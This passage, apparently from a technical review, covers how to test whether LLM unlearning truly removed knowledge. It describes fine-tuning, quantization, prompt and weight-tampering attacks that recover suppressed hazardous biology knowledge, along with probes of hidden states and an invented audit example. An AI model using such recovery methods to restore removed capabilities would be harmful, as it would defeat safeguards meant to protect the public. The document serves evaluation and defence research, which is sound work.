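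The drift is much larger when a tester takes the worst case for each question, counting a fact as known if the model gets any version right. With five independent guesses at a four-choice question, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. With ten it is 94%, so a model that only guessed would appear to know almost every fact. Singh and colleagues use this rule for JensUn, but with written answers, which are much harder to guess.

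As in a relearning sweep, the tester should compare the highest score with the control's own maximum, or choose the version on one half of the questions and score it on the other. A stricter threshold also works. To keep the risk of a false alarm across 20 versions to 5%, the tester should test each version at the 0.25% level, which requires a score above 28.4% on 1,273 questions or about 37% on 100. Small sets such as the boundary questions can therefore reveal a collapse but not a modest recovery.

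## Looking for residue inside the model

A model may pass every test so far only because nobody found the right question or training text. A tester who has the weights can also search the hidden states for the forgotten facts. This is worth doing when the model's answers reveal nothing and the developer claims the knowledge is gone. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare this search to reading a program's source code instead of only attacking it from outside.

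### Probes and layer readouts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers; the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 16. Each layer updates the hidden state of every token, and after the last layer the *output head* turns that state into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something, such as the answer to a question, from the hidden states. Lynch and colleagues' classifiers in the early Harry Potter study were probes. A *layer readout*, often called the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and sends an intermediate hidden state to an existing output head, which requires no training.

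The main objection to probes is that a probe may learn the answer from its own training. Suppose a tester trains one on the hidden states for "In which city was Sigrun Halvane born?" with "Bergen" as the target. A large enough probe can learn to output "Bergen" for any state that encodes her name, even if the model contains no information about her. Scoring the probe on facts left out of its training helps, but some of those facts can be inferred from related ones, as in relearning. The tester should therefore train an identical probe on the retrained model and compare the two probes' scores.

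A layer readout can't learn the answer itself, but it can miss knowledge the model still has. Unlearning may shift the hidden states so that the output head no longer fits them, even though later layers could still use them. Lee, Kim and Jo give an example from a model trained to prefer refusals, where the answer is "historical fiction". At layer 13, the readout's log-probability for the answer was 2.47 lower in the unlearned model than in the original, but only 0.93 lower in the retrained model. The unlearned model is unlikely to know less than the retrained one, so its larger drop probably reflects a shift in the hidden states. Across all layers, the fact was 80% erased according to the readout and 21% erased according to the method described next.

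### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo's Unlearning Depth Score copies hidden states into the original model, which still knows the facts and can use any trace of them in the copied states. For each forget-set question, the tester takes these steps:

1. Mark the words in the reference answer that carry the fact. Feed the original model the question and the answer, and record the log-probability of each marked token.
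2. Run the retrained model on the same text. At one layer, copy its hidden states into the original model at the positions that predict the marked tokens, and let the original model's later layers finish the computation.
3. Record how far the average log-probability of the marked tokens falls. Repeat this for each layer, and keep the layers where the fall, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}$, is more than 0.05.
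4. Repeat the copying with the unlearned model's hidden states to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$.
5. Divide the second fall by the first at each layer, limit the ratio to the range from 0 to 1, and average the ratios, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's states did more harm.

$$\text{Depth score} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

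Suppose the original model gives the marked tokens an average log-probability of −0.1, and only two layers pass the threshold. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | With retrained states | With unlearned states | Fall, retrained | Fall, unlearned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 14 | −1.7 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.25 + 1.6 \times 0.50}{0.4 + 1.6} = \frac{0.9}{2.0} = 0.45$$

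Each ratio is one minus the recovered fraction for that layer, so a depth score of 0.45 corresponds to a recovered fraction of 0.55. A model's overall score is the average over its questions.

Lee, Kim and Jo checked the method by scoring Llama models of three sizes that had been trained without some or all of the forget set.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
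|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the two middle rows are a real test. The first row copies the original model's states into itself, which should change nothing, and the last row compares the retrained model with itself, so their scores are 0 and 1 by construction. The middle rows' scores are close to the right shares. But these models had seen some facts and never seen others, so the check doesn't show that a score of 0.5 on a single fact means half of that fact is gone.

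This score ranked first in the comparison of 20 metrics. A value of 0.77 best separated models with the facts from models without them, and Lee, Kim and Jo suggest using it as a threshold for calling a model erased.

In one of their results, a model trained to refuse scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions, of which there were only 21, and below 0.05 on every other type. They suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that "yes" is the first word of the answer, where the model would begin its refusal. With other questions, the test gives the model an opening such as "The author's full name is" before it measures anything, so the model is already past the point where it would refuse. If so, even the 0.62 may reflect the refusal more than any loss of knowledge.

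Meaningless hidden states would also lower the answer's probability, and because the score is capped at 1, a damaged model looks the same as one that has forgotten correctly. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore recommend reporting utility alongside the score. They leave open how the score would work for answers longer than TOFU's short facts.

They also propose that testers could skip quantization and relearning for models with a high score, because the score changes little under either. This shows that the measure is stable, but they don't report whether models scoring above 0.77 start giving the forgotten answers after relearning, which a tester would need to know before skipping those tests.

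### A probe that writes answers

In September 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues published a study of hidden states in models unlearned on TOFU, the MUSE news articles and the WMDP biology questions. For each layer, they trained a probe, a copy of the output head, to generate forget-set answers from that layer's states. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions and scored it on the other 20%.

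On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more through the models' hidden states than through their answers. On the news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for word-for-word recall in its output. Unlearning reduced this to 22.5 with gradient difference, 13.9 with SimNPO and almost zero with NPO, SURE and SAM, but the probes still recovered a good deal of the text at several layers. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP biology, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, yet the probe recovered substantially more from its hidden states.

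They back this up with a theoretical argument. An output head $W$ turns a hidden state into scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If a direction $v$ in the hidden state satisfies $Wv = \lambda \mathbf{1}$, moving along $v$ adds the same amount to every token's score, and the probabilities don't change:

$$\text{softmax}(z + \lambda \mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(z)$$

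A model could therefore hold information along $v$ that never affects its next word. This shows that suppression at the output head is possible, but not that unlearning methods work this way.

Their theorem goes further and compares how much information about the answer the hidden state and the output contain. The comparison is uneven because only the output measure excludes information already in the question. The model computes its hidden state from the question and the answer so far, so once those are fixed, no information about the correct answer is left to measure. By the output measure, even the original model would leak nothing.

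The larger problem is that the experiments include no reported probe trained on a retrained model. One example question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the answer is 2005. Three unlearned models gave the wrong year, but probes at layer 28 recovered 2005 from all three. The couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005. Llama 2 could have learned that from its pretraining data, so a model not trained on the news article might well produce the same year.

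The probes are also large. An output head for the one-billion-parameter Llama has about 263 million weights (2,048 numbers in each hidden state times 128,256 tokens). Reisizadeh and colleagues stop training early, which limits memorization, but they describe splitting the questions without mentioning whether all questions about an author stay on the same side of the split. If they don't, a probe could learn about an author from some questions and use that to answer the rest. Their results show that the answers are easier to get from the hidden states than from the output, but not how much of that comes from the forget set.

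### Counting residue in bits

The audit that Goel, Ritter and Gurevych published in January 2026 does include a retrained model. The audit tests *membership* (whether a text was in the forget set) but does not examine what the text contains.

They train two simple linear classifiers to predict membership from the final layer. One uses the original model's hidden states ($B$), the other uses the unlearned model's ($U$), and a penalty pushes the two to make the same predictions. With $Y$ for membership, *residual knowledge* is the information that both classifiers can extract while agreeing:

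$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1 = f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y|B) + H_{f_2}(Y|U)\right]$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about membership before looking at the model, which is 1 bit if half the texts are members. The other terms measure the classifiers' prediction errors. Perfect prediction from both models would give 1 bit and guessing would give 0. *Unlearned knowledge* is the information in the original model that this shared part doesn't cover. The table shows the TOFU results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama, with the sum added.

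| Method | Unlearned, bits | Residual, bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The retrained model had 0.002 bits of residual knowledge, and all five methods left more. According to the paper's equations, the two parts add up to the total membership information in the original model, which is the same for every method, so the sum should be constant. But it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, which suggests an estimation error nearly as large as the differences between methods. The same pattern appears in the results for Gemma and Qwen.

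The paper also leaves the comparison group unclear. Its example of a harmless question comes from the retain set. If all the non-members come from there, the retrained model has trained on them but not on the other group, and a classifier should easily tell the two apart. A value of 0.002 would then be hard to explain. Newly written questions about other invented authors would fit the result better and make a fairer test.

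Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't show that the information is gone. This matters most for RMU, which looks best here but did badly under the answer-writing probe. The audit covers only the final layer and tests only for membership, so RMU could do well on it while earlier layers still hold the answers. Deeb and Roger's relearning tests also recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, so RMU's estimate of 0.08 bits shouldn't reassure a developer who needs the content removed.

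### A probe that found almost nothing

Dorna and colleagues got a very different result when they added probing to OpenUnlearning. They took hidden states from layer 11 of the 16-layer Llama and read them through an output head trained only on the retain set. The probed models scored poorly on every metric, with no clear trend.

Their head was never trained on the forgotten answers, so it avoids the main objection to probes, but it also couldn't adapt to the changes unlearning made to the hidden states. Low scores would be evidence of removal only if the original model scored well through the same head. If every model does badly without its last five layers, the test can't detect residue.

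Lee, Kim and Jo's results suggest that the test was too weak. They used a Llama model of the same size and the same forget set, and their layer readout distinguished models with the facts from models without them with an AUC of 0.93. At each layer, they compared the answer's log-probability with the retrained model's, which can reveal small differences even where a shortened model can't write a usable answer. Settling the disagreement would require training one head on the retain set and another on part of the forget set, then testing both on the original, unlearned and retrained models.

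### When readable residue counts as a failure

If a probe finds forgotten material in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, then a claim that the records' influence was removed is false, even if no prompt or further training has brought the material out and no one can exploit the difference. A claim about ordinary use can still hold, since users see only the model's answers.

Whether residue disproves a claim that a capability was removed depends on what the probe found. Detecting that a biology paper was in the training data doesn't help anyone use what the paper says. A probe that writes out hazardous answers it wasn't trained on is more serious. Training such a probe is a form of relearning with the rest of the model frozen, and anyone who has the weights can do it. If the same probe fails on a control model, it has extracted knowledge from the unlearned model, and the claim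 is false.

A low depth score is weaker evidence against a capability claim, because extracting the fact this way requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can query it for the fact directly. The score is more useful as a reason to try more relearning settings before accepting a pass.

It is still unclear how well internal residue predicts recovery. Goel and colleagues report correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 between residual knowledge and the success of fine-tuning attacks, which would account for about 36% to 50% of the variation. The correlations for a membership-inference score were lower, at 0.39 to 0.51.

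Reisizadeh and colleagues test this more directly with PARS, which trains the model to defeat probes while it unlearns. On TOFU, its entailment score rose from 13.0% before relearning to 20.4% afterwards. NPO rose from 18.6% to the same 20.4%, so training against probes gave no lasting advantage on this measure. On the news articles, PARS did better than SAM after relearning, scoring 26.8 against 41.3 for word-for-word recall and 45.3 against 50.1 for questions. Those scores are 35% and 10% lower, although the paper's text gives the reductions as 61% and 19%.

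### Dependence on a retrained model

Without a retrained model, a tester can copy the unlearned model's states into the original and record the fall in log-probability. Lee, Kim and Jo found that this measure ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. It can help a developer choose between methods, but it can't show that any of them has removed enough, because there is no result from a model that never saw the data to compare against.

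A model pretrained on filtered data is the best available control for hazardous knowledge, but it wouldn't solve this for the depth score. Two networks trained separately from scratch generally encode the same information differently, so the original model couldn't use the copied states, and the fall would reflect that mismatch as well as missing knowledge. The retrained models for TOFU avoid the mismatch because they start from the same base model as the original. Probes can use a filtered model as a control because the tester trains a separate probe on each model.

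## Reading the results together

The recovered fractions may differ from one scenario to another. Each scenario has to be run on three models, so testers would save a lot of work if one scenario could replace another.

### Prompt attacks and weight attacks

The largest comparison of attacks began as a 2024 workshop paper, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, in which Che, Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against five attacks on the prompt and five on the weights or hidden states. In the longer version, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), they used six attacks on the weights or hidden states. They used each method to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight checkpoints per method. They also included one published model, for a total of 65.

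The prompt attacks add text meant to work with any question. The other attacks perturb hidden states, prune 15% of the weights, or fine-tune the model on biology papers or Wikipedia text. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for the best checkpoint of each method. The recovered fractions are calculated here from those scores, using the original model's score under its own best attack and 25% in place of a retrained model's score.

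| Method | Asked directly | Best prompt attack | Best weight or hidden-state attack | Fraction, prompt | Fraction, weight or hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original* | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
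| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| RMU + adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

(Representation rerouting turns the hidden states of forget-set text away from their original direction. PB&J projects hidden states so as to hurt performance on the forget set and little else.)

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. They conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what an unseen prompt attack could recover.

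The score after a weight or hidden-state attack works better as an upper limit on what prompts can recover than as an estimate of it. Seven of the eight methods in the table end up between 0.57 and 0.71 after the best such attack, whether prompts had brought them to 0.27 or 0.39. The rank correlation between the prompt scores and the attack scores is about −0.16, which is very uncertain with only eight methods. A model that resists fine-tuning will probably resist prompts too, but failure under fine-tuning doesn't show whether a model will leak to someone who can only ask questions.

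Che and colleagues also report that three principal components explain 89% of the variation in attack success, so about three numbers can describe a model's resilience to 11 attacks. This doesn't mean that three tests are enough, because the components depend on which attacks and models were included. Che and colleagues don't describe rescaling the attack results, so the attacks with the widest spread count most, and the first component mainly separates fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. Many of the 65 models are also successive checkpoints from the same training run.

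The pairwise correlations are more useful for planning. Prompt attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a fifth prompt search adds little to the other four. Attacks on weights and hidden states correlate less strongly, both with one another and with prompt attacks. But the prompt attacks in these figures all work by adding strings to a question. Che and colleagues dropped translations and long lists of examples because neither ever worked in their set-up, and they did not test indirect questions.

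Results also transfer poorly between tasks. Success in attacking WMDP predicted little about results on a separate biology test from the Institute, after controlling for the overall correlation between the two tests (0.64). Only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text kept some predictive value.

Fan and colleagues found that resistance to prompt attacks correlates more closely with resistance to in-domain relearning than with resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. They suggest that both prompt attacks and in-domain relearning use forget-set material to look for the worst case. Che and colleagues' clustering suggests the opposite, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The choice of attack may explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues used a gradient-guided search. Damage to the models could also explain part of the correlation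 Fan and colleagues found, since they note that methods like NPO may resist prompts because the model can no longer write properly. Until someone runs both designs on the same models, neither kind of fine-tuning can replace prompt tests.

### Why quantization still needs its own test

Che and colleagues' 11 attacks don't include quantization. Pruning is the closest, but it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Their results therefore can't show whether a model that withstands fine-tuning would also withstand quantization to 4 bits.

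Khan and Sohel ran both kinds of test on TOFU, and two methods swapped ranks from one test to the other. For the fine-tuning test, they trained each model for 50 steps on 200 general instruction examples. SCRUB is gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

| Method | Forget-set accuracy before | Simulated 4 bits | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.436 |
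| SCRUB | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.113 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.222 |

SalUn did better than SCRUB at 4 bits but worse after fine-tuning, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would choose the method that does worse on the other. The evidence is weak because the 4-bit rounding was simulated and the fine-tuning results come from one seed. With another seed, SalUn's 4-bit score rose to 0.147, which is still lower, and therefore better, than SCRUB's.

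The best argument for dropping quantization comes from *RepSelect*. On WMDP biology, fine-tuning on related data recovered at least as much as any other attack, including rounding to 4 and 8 bits, for every method compared. But quantization has generally recovered little on WMDP, while on MUSE it brought back most of the material. Even where relearning always recovers more, quantization still gives cleaner evidence. Zhang and colleagues also treat it more as a condition of deployment than as an attack.

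### Five patterns

Below, a model "fails" a scenario if it still works and its recovered fraction is clearly above zero.

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails quantization only | Unlearning changed the weights so little that rounding cancels it | The forgetting is fragile, and any small disturbance undoes it | Add random noise as large as the rounding error |
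| Fails relearning only | The knowledge is suppressed by changes large enough to survive rounding | The relearning text taught the answers | Relearn on unrelated text |
| Fails rewording only | Unlearning acted on certain wordings or formats | The new wording helps any model to guess | Put the same wording to the retrained model, with matched retain questions |
| Passes all, utility lost | The model can't answer questions | The knowledge is gone and other abilities went with it | Repair general ability with unrelated instruction data, then score again |
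| Passes all, utility kept | The attacks were too weak | The knowledge is gone | Run the same attacks on a model known to hold hidden knowledge |

**Quantization only.** *Forgetting Only What Matters* gives the usual explanation, that a weight's values before and after unlearning fall in the same rounding interval. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead describes unlearning as reaching a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weights outside which the forgotten behaviour returns. Both explanations fit the second paper's tests on the MUSE news articles, in which unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits.

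Knowledge can return after quantization because the unlearned and original weights round to the same values, or because the forgetting sits in a sharp minimum and small changes to the weights undo it. Adding noise can help distinguish the two. The tester calculates the rounding error of every weight in the unlearned model, shuffles the errors within each weight matrix and adds them to the weights. This disturbs the model by the same amount as quantization without moving it towards the values it shares with the original. If the knowledge still returns, the forgetting was fragile. Light fine-tuning should also undo forgetting that sits in a sharp minimum, so shared rounding is the more likely explanation when a model fails quantization but passes a good relearning test. But quantization has shown that the knowledge is still there, so the tester should first suspect the relearning settings and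 try a wider range of them.

**Relearning only.** After many deletion requests in a row, a model can reach a state where only relearning restores its performance. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that once such a model's general performance had collapsed, relearning restored it, but quantization, prompt attacks and worked examples from the forget set did not. They sort results into four groups by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that retained abilities collapse too.

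The definition of "reversible" forgetting is flawed because even a model retrained without the forget set could meet it. Forgetting counts as reversible if relearning nearly restores the original score, and the relearning text in the main test is the forget set itself.

Very short training is better evidence. Che and colleagues gave their models a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step can hardly teach that much biology. (They also say that all their fine-tuning ran for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps on 400.)

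**Rewording only.** Che and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern should be rare, because fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as a prompt does. When it appears, the relearning test may have been too weak, or the prompt may have hinted at the answer. Che and colleagues' ELM model returned to 0.71 when they attacked its weights or hidden states, so the ELM models that recovered with harmless example questions probably don't fit this pattern.

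*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* argues that only prompts test the unlearned model, because fine-tuning produces a new one. In its own test, prompts that emphasise key words recovered about twice as much as sampling answers at random. The objection holds for a hosted model that only the company can train, but not for published weights, which users will train. It also doesn't explain why the fine-tuned model knows the facts when a retrained model given the same fine-tuning does not.

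**Everything passed, utility lost.** *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) includes an example of the repair test on the MUSE news articles. Unlearning had lowered the model's MMLU score to 33.2, and training on ordinary instruction data raised it to 40.8. The score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, while the score on retain-set questions rose only from 51.6 to 53.8. General repair should have raised the two scores more evenly, so most of the increase on the forgotten articles looks like recovered knowledge, although a comparison with a retrained model given the same data would make the case firmer. Word-for-word recall rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, so a tester who used only that measure would have missed the recovery.

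Fine-tuning does not always restore performance on the forget set. Khan and Sohel's SAF model had a retain accuracy of 0.045 before fine-tuning and scored 0.000 on the forget set afterward. They count this as robustness, but they give no retain score after fine-tuning. If the model still could not answer anything, the result is inconclusive.

**If a model passes every test and keeps its utility**, the table still lists weak attacks as the most likely explanation. In Che and colleagues' comparison, attacks recovered more than 30 points from every method that preserved utility. Removal is more plausible for facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's results with random birth years suggest. The choice of measure can also hide a recovery. Lee, Kim and Jo found that extraction strength and ROUGE dropped after 4-bit quantization in many of their 150 models.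 Deeb and Roger's half-frozen model is a suitable positive control. If the attacks recover its facts, the next step should be to search the hidden states.

### A worked audit

This example and its scores are invented. A company fine-tuned Tarn, an eight-billion-parameter model, on its service documents. These included 200 manuals for electronic locks, some of which explain how to open a lock without its key. The lock maker has withdrawn permission to use the manuals, so the company applies an unlearning method to the fine-tuned model to remove them. It also trains a second copy of the base model on only the remaining documents, and this copy serves as the retrained model.

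The auditor sets aside 100 manuals as relearning text and writes 400 questions about the other 100. Every scenario uses these same 400 questions, plus 400 about the retain set. Scores are entailment scores in percent. For relearning, the auditor chooses each model's learning rate and stopping point using a separate set of questions.

| Test | Forget set: original, unlearned, retrained | Recovered fraction | Retain set: original, unlearned, retrained |
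|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 16 bits | 78, 14, 12 | 0.03 | 80, 74, 81 |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 70, 14, 11 | 0.05 | 73, 68, 74 |
| Relearning, unrelated instructions | 76, 33, 13 | 0.32 | 79, 76, 80 |
| Relearning, the other 100 manuals | 80, 47, 22 | 0.43 | 79, 77, 80 |
| Reworded questions | 71, 15, 12 | 0.05 | 74, 69, 75 |

The unlearned model keeps most of its retain score throughout, so inability to answer doesn't explain its low forget-set scores.

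The unlearned model scores 3 points above the retrained model both after quantization and on reworded questions. With 400 questions and scores this low, the standard error of a difference is about 2.4 points, which gives both recovered fractions a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.13. The model passes the audit, but it may still retain a small amount of the knowledge it was meant to forget.

Relearning gives a different result. After training on instructions that have nothing to do with locks, the unlearned model scores 33 and the retrained model 13. The 20-point gap has a standard error of 2.9, so the fraction lies between about 0.23 and 0.41. This is the "fails relearning only" pattern. The rival explanation is that the instructions taught the manuals' contents, but they can't have, since the retrained model gained only 1 point from them. Better general ability is also an unlikely explanation,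 because the retain score rose by only 2 points. The test on the other manuals gives a higher fraction, but the retrained model also gained 10 points there, so the auditor relies mainly on the unrelated instructions.

The verdicts are:

- **The model behaves as if it had never trained on the manuals: rejected.** The retrained model went through the same training and did not start answering.
- **The model lacks the capability: rejected.** Anyone with the weights can bring back a good part of it using ordinary instruction data.
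- **The model won't reveal the material in ordinary use: supported for a hosted 4-bit copy that users can't train**, in the wordings tested and with one answer per question. The auditor would still need to sample repeated answers and run the rewordings on the 4-bit copy itself. If the company publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning, the verdict no longer holds.

Recovered fractions from different scenarios aren't equally precise, because an intervention can shrink the gap between the two reference models. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization lowered the original model's score on the MUSE news questions by 12.1 points and raised the retrained model's by 2.8, which cut the gap from 33.9 points to 19.0. An unlearned model's score 3 points above the retrained model's would give a recovered fraction of 0.09 at full precision and 0.16 at 4 bits.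 An auditor should therefore compare intervals before saying that one scenario recovered more than another.

### Compress, fine-tune, then reword

People who download an open model often load it at 4 bits to fit it on one graphics card, train a small adapter on their own data, and then ask it questions in their own words. No published study appears to have run that sequence on an unlearned model. Che and colleagues, Fan and colleagues and *RepSelect* apply their attacks one at a time.

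Khan and Sohel come closest. They used adapters to unlearn on a 4-bit base model, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on general instructions in the test described above. But they compressed the model before unlearning, whereas a user would compress it afterward, and they report no tests with reworded questions. Their work still shows that the order of operations matters, because the recovery after simulated rounding of the adapters disappeared when they merged the adapters into the model before loading it at 4 bits.

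Steps that are harmless alone may undo unlearning when combined. Rounding could cancel part of the unlearning, leaving less for fine-tuning to reverse. Rephrasing the question could then bring out an answer that the model was still unlikely to give to the original wording. The steps may also interfere with each other, since rounding can damage the model or erase the small changes that a merged adapter makes.

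Suppose the auditor loads all three versions of Tarn at 4 bits, trains adapters on the unrelated instructions and asks the reworded questions. The original scores 68, the unlearned model 41 and the retrained model 14, so the recovered fraction is 27/54, or 0.50. Retain scores are 72, 70 and 73. These numbers are also invented. Combining the steps recovered more than any one of them alone, for which the largest fraction was 0.32. To find out which step matters, the auditor leaves out one step at a time and scores the models again.

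Three precisions, three kinds of training text and six wordings give 54 combinations for each model, or 162 in all. Most of the effort goes into training, so the auditor can save work by training fewer models and testing every wording on each. A reasonable plan is to run the single scenarios first, then combine the strongest benign setting from each, and add whatever sequence users are most likely to follow. To keep the sequence benign, no step should use forget-set text, even in the sample text that some quantizers use for calibration. Chen and colleagues also keep their calibration text free of such material. The retrained model has to go through the whole sequence as well, because its scores after the individual steps can't show their combined effect.

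## What a common protocol would have to fix

Two testers can run the same scenario on the same model and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different training text, learning rates or measures. Shared software removes some of these differences. Before OpenUnlearning, even NPO's formula differed between the TOFU and MUSE code, and RMU was implemented only for WMDP. OpenUnlearning, a library by Dorna and colleagues, puts nine methods and 16 measures behind a common interface, so a researcher who adds a method once can run it on all three benchmarks. A configuration file records each experiment's settings. The TOFU and MUSE repositories now direct users to the library, which also offers more than 450 trained models for testing.

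But a library can run almost any protocol, and researchers still have to agree on one.

### What existing suites specify

The table compares the settings in the study by Fan and colleagues and in four suites: OpenUnlearning (Dorna and colleagues), WMDP++ (Diamant and colleagues), Leak-Resistant Unlearning (Qian and colleagues) and Open-MMUnlearning (Chen and colleagues). A dash means that the suite does not include the scenario.

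| Suite or study | Scenarios | Data | Relearning steps and rate | Quantizer and bits | Controls | Metric | Utility check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | Relearning, quantization, hidden states | TOFU, all 400 forget-set questions | One pass at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | Retrained model | 12 metrics under comparison | Excludes models that lose over 20% |
| WMDP++ | Added text and examples, three prompt attacks | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | – | – | Original model | Multiple-choice accuracy, highest of three attacks | MMLU, boundary questions |
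| Leak-Resistant Unlearning | Multi-step questions, repeated sampling, emphasised key words, quantization | Wikidata facts, Harry Potter | – | Follows Zhang and colleagues | Original model | Share of accuracy lost, share recovered | Big Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) |
| Open-MMUnlearning | Quantization, relearning, hidden states, five input attacks, five membership attacks | Invented and real people, with pictures | Tester declares a budget | 4 bits, each quantizer reported separately | Retrained model, matched retain questions | Change in correct answers, composite scores | Retain set, seven general benchmarks |
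| Fan and colleagues | Relearning, unrelated fine-tuning, quantization, prompt attacks | WMDP biology papers, three unrelated tasks, MUSE books | 100 steps of 4 examples or 250 of 32, at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 and 4 bits | No control model in relearning or quantization | Multiple-choice accuracy, entailment score | MMLU, following instructions, mathematics |

A model could pass WMDP++ even if quantizing it to 4 bits restores all the unlearned material, or pass Leak-Resistant Unlearning even if it relearns the material in a few training steps. Only OpenUnlearning and Open-MMUnlearning compare how an unlearned model relearns with how a retrained model does.

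### Two meanings of "robust to relearning"

The relearning tests in Dorna et al. and Fan et al. both use a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and show the model 400 examples of in-domain text, so a short description would make them sound identical.

OpenUnlearning retrains the model on the forget-set questions and answers, where one pass takes 13 updates at a batch size of 32, and then tests it on the same facts. The result shows how quickly a model picks up answers it has just seen. Fan and colleagues make 100 smaller updates on biology papers and test the model with multiple-choice questions that the papers may or may not answer. Their result shows how much performance in-domain text restores, whether through recovery or new learning.

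Papers also use "robust" to describe different things. OpenUnlearning gives extraction strength, a metric, a relearning score of 0.68, which reflects how far the metric can be trusted when it indicates that a model has forgotten something. In the comparison of unlearning methods by Chen and colleagues, RMU's relearning score of 0.80 reflects how badly the model does on forget-set questions after relearning, not how much relearning changed its performance. The original model scores 0.759 and the retrained model 0.760, so they count as about equally robust to relearning, even though the original still holds all the material and the retrained model never saw it.

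### The Open-MMUnlearning protocol

The written protocol in Open-MMUnlearning is stricter than that score suggests. Chen and colleagues define recovery as a difference in the share of held-out forget-set questions that the model answers correctly:

$$R = A_f(M_{\text{attacked}}) - A_f(M_{\text{unlearned}})$$

The attacked model is the unlearned model after quantization or relearning, or the unlearned model given altered input. Under the rules described earlier, relearning uses separate examples for training and scoring, though the training examples can still be related to the forgotten person. The retrained model gets the same declared relearning budget as the unlearned model, including the rank of any adapters.

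The protocol counts round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ as separate attacks because they place their quantization grids differently and use calibration text differently. For each attack, the tester records the quantizer, the number of weights that share a step size, the calibration text and the number format used in computation.

Matched control questions show whether a change in score is specific to the forgotten material. Suppose rounding an unlearned model's weights raises its score on forget-set questions from 10% to 22%. If its score on matched retain-set questions also rises, from 50% to 61%, a general improvement explains nearly all of the gain. If the retain-set score stays at 50%, the gain is specific to the forget set.

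That rule can also miss a real failure, because quantization may restore scores on the forget and retain sets together, as it did for the seemingly ruined model in Mishra and Mehreen's test. When the retain score rises that much, almost any recovery on the forget set would look nonspecific. A common protocol should therefore require comparison with the retrained model in quantization tests too, and use matched questions as a second check.

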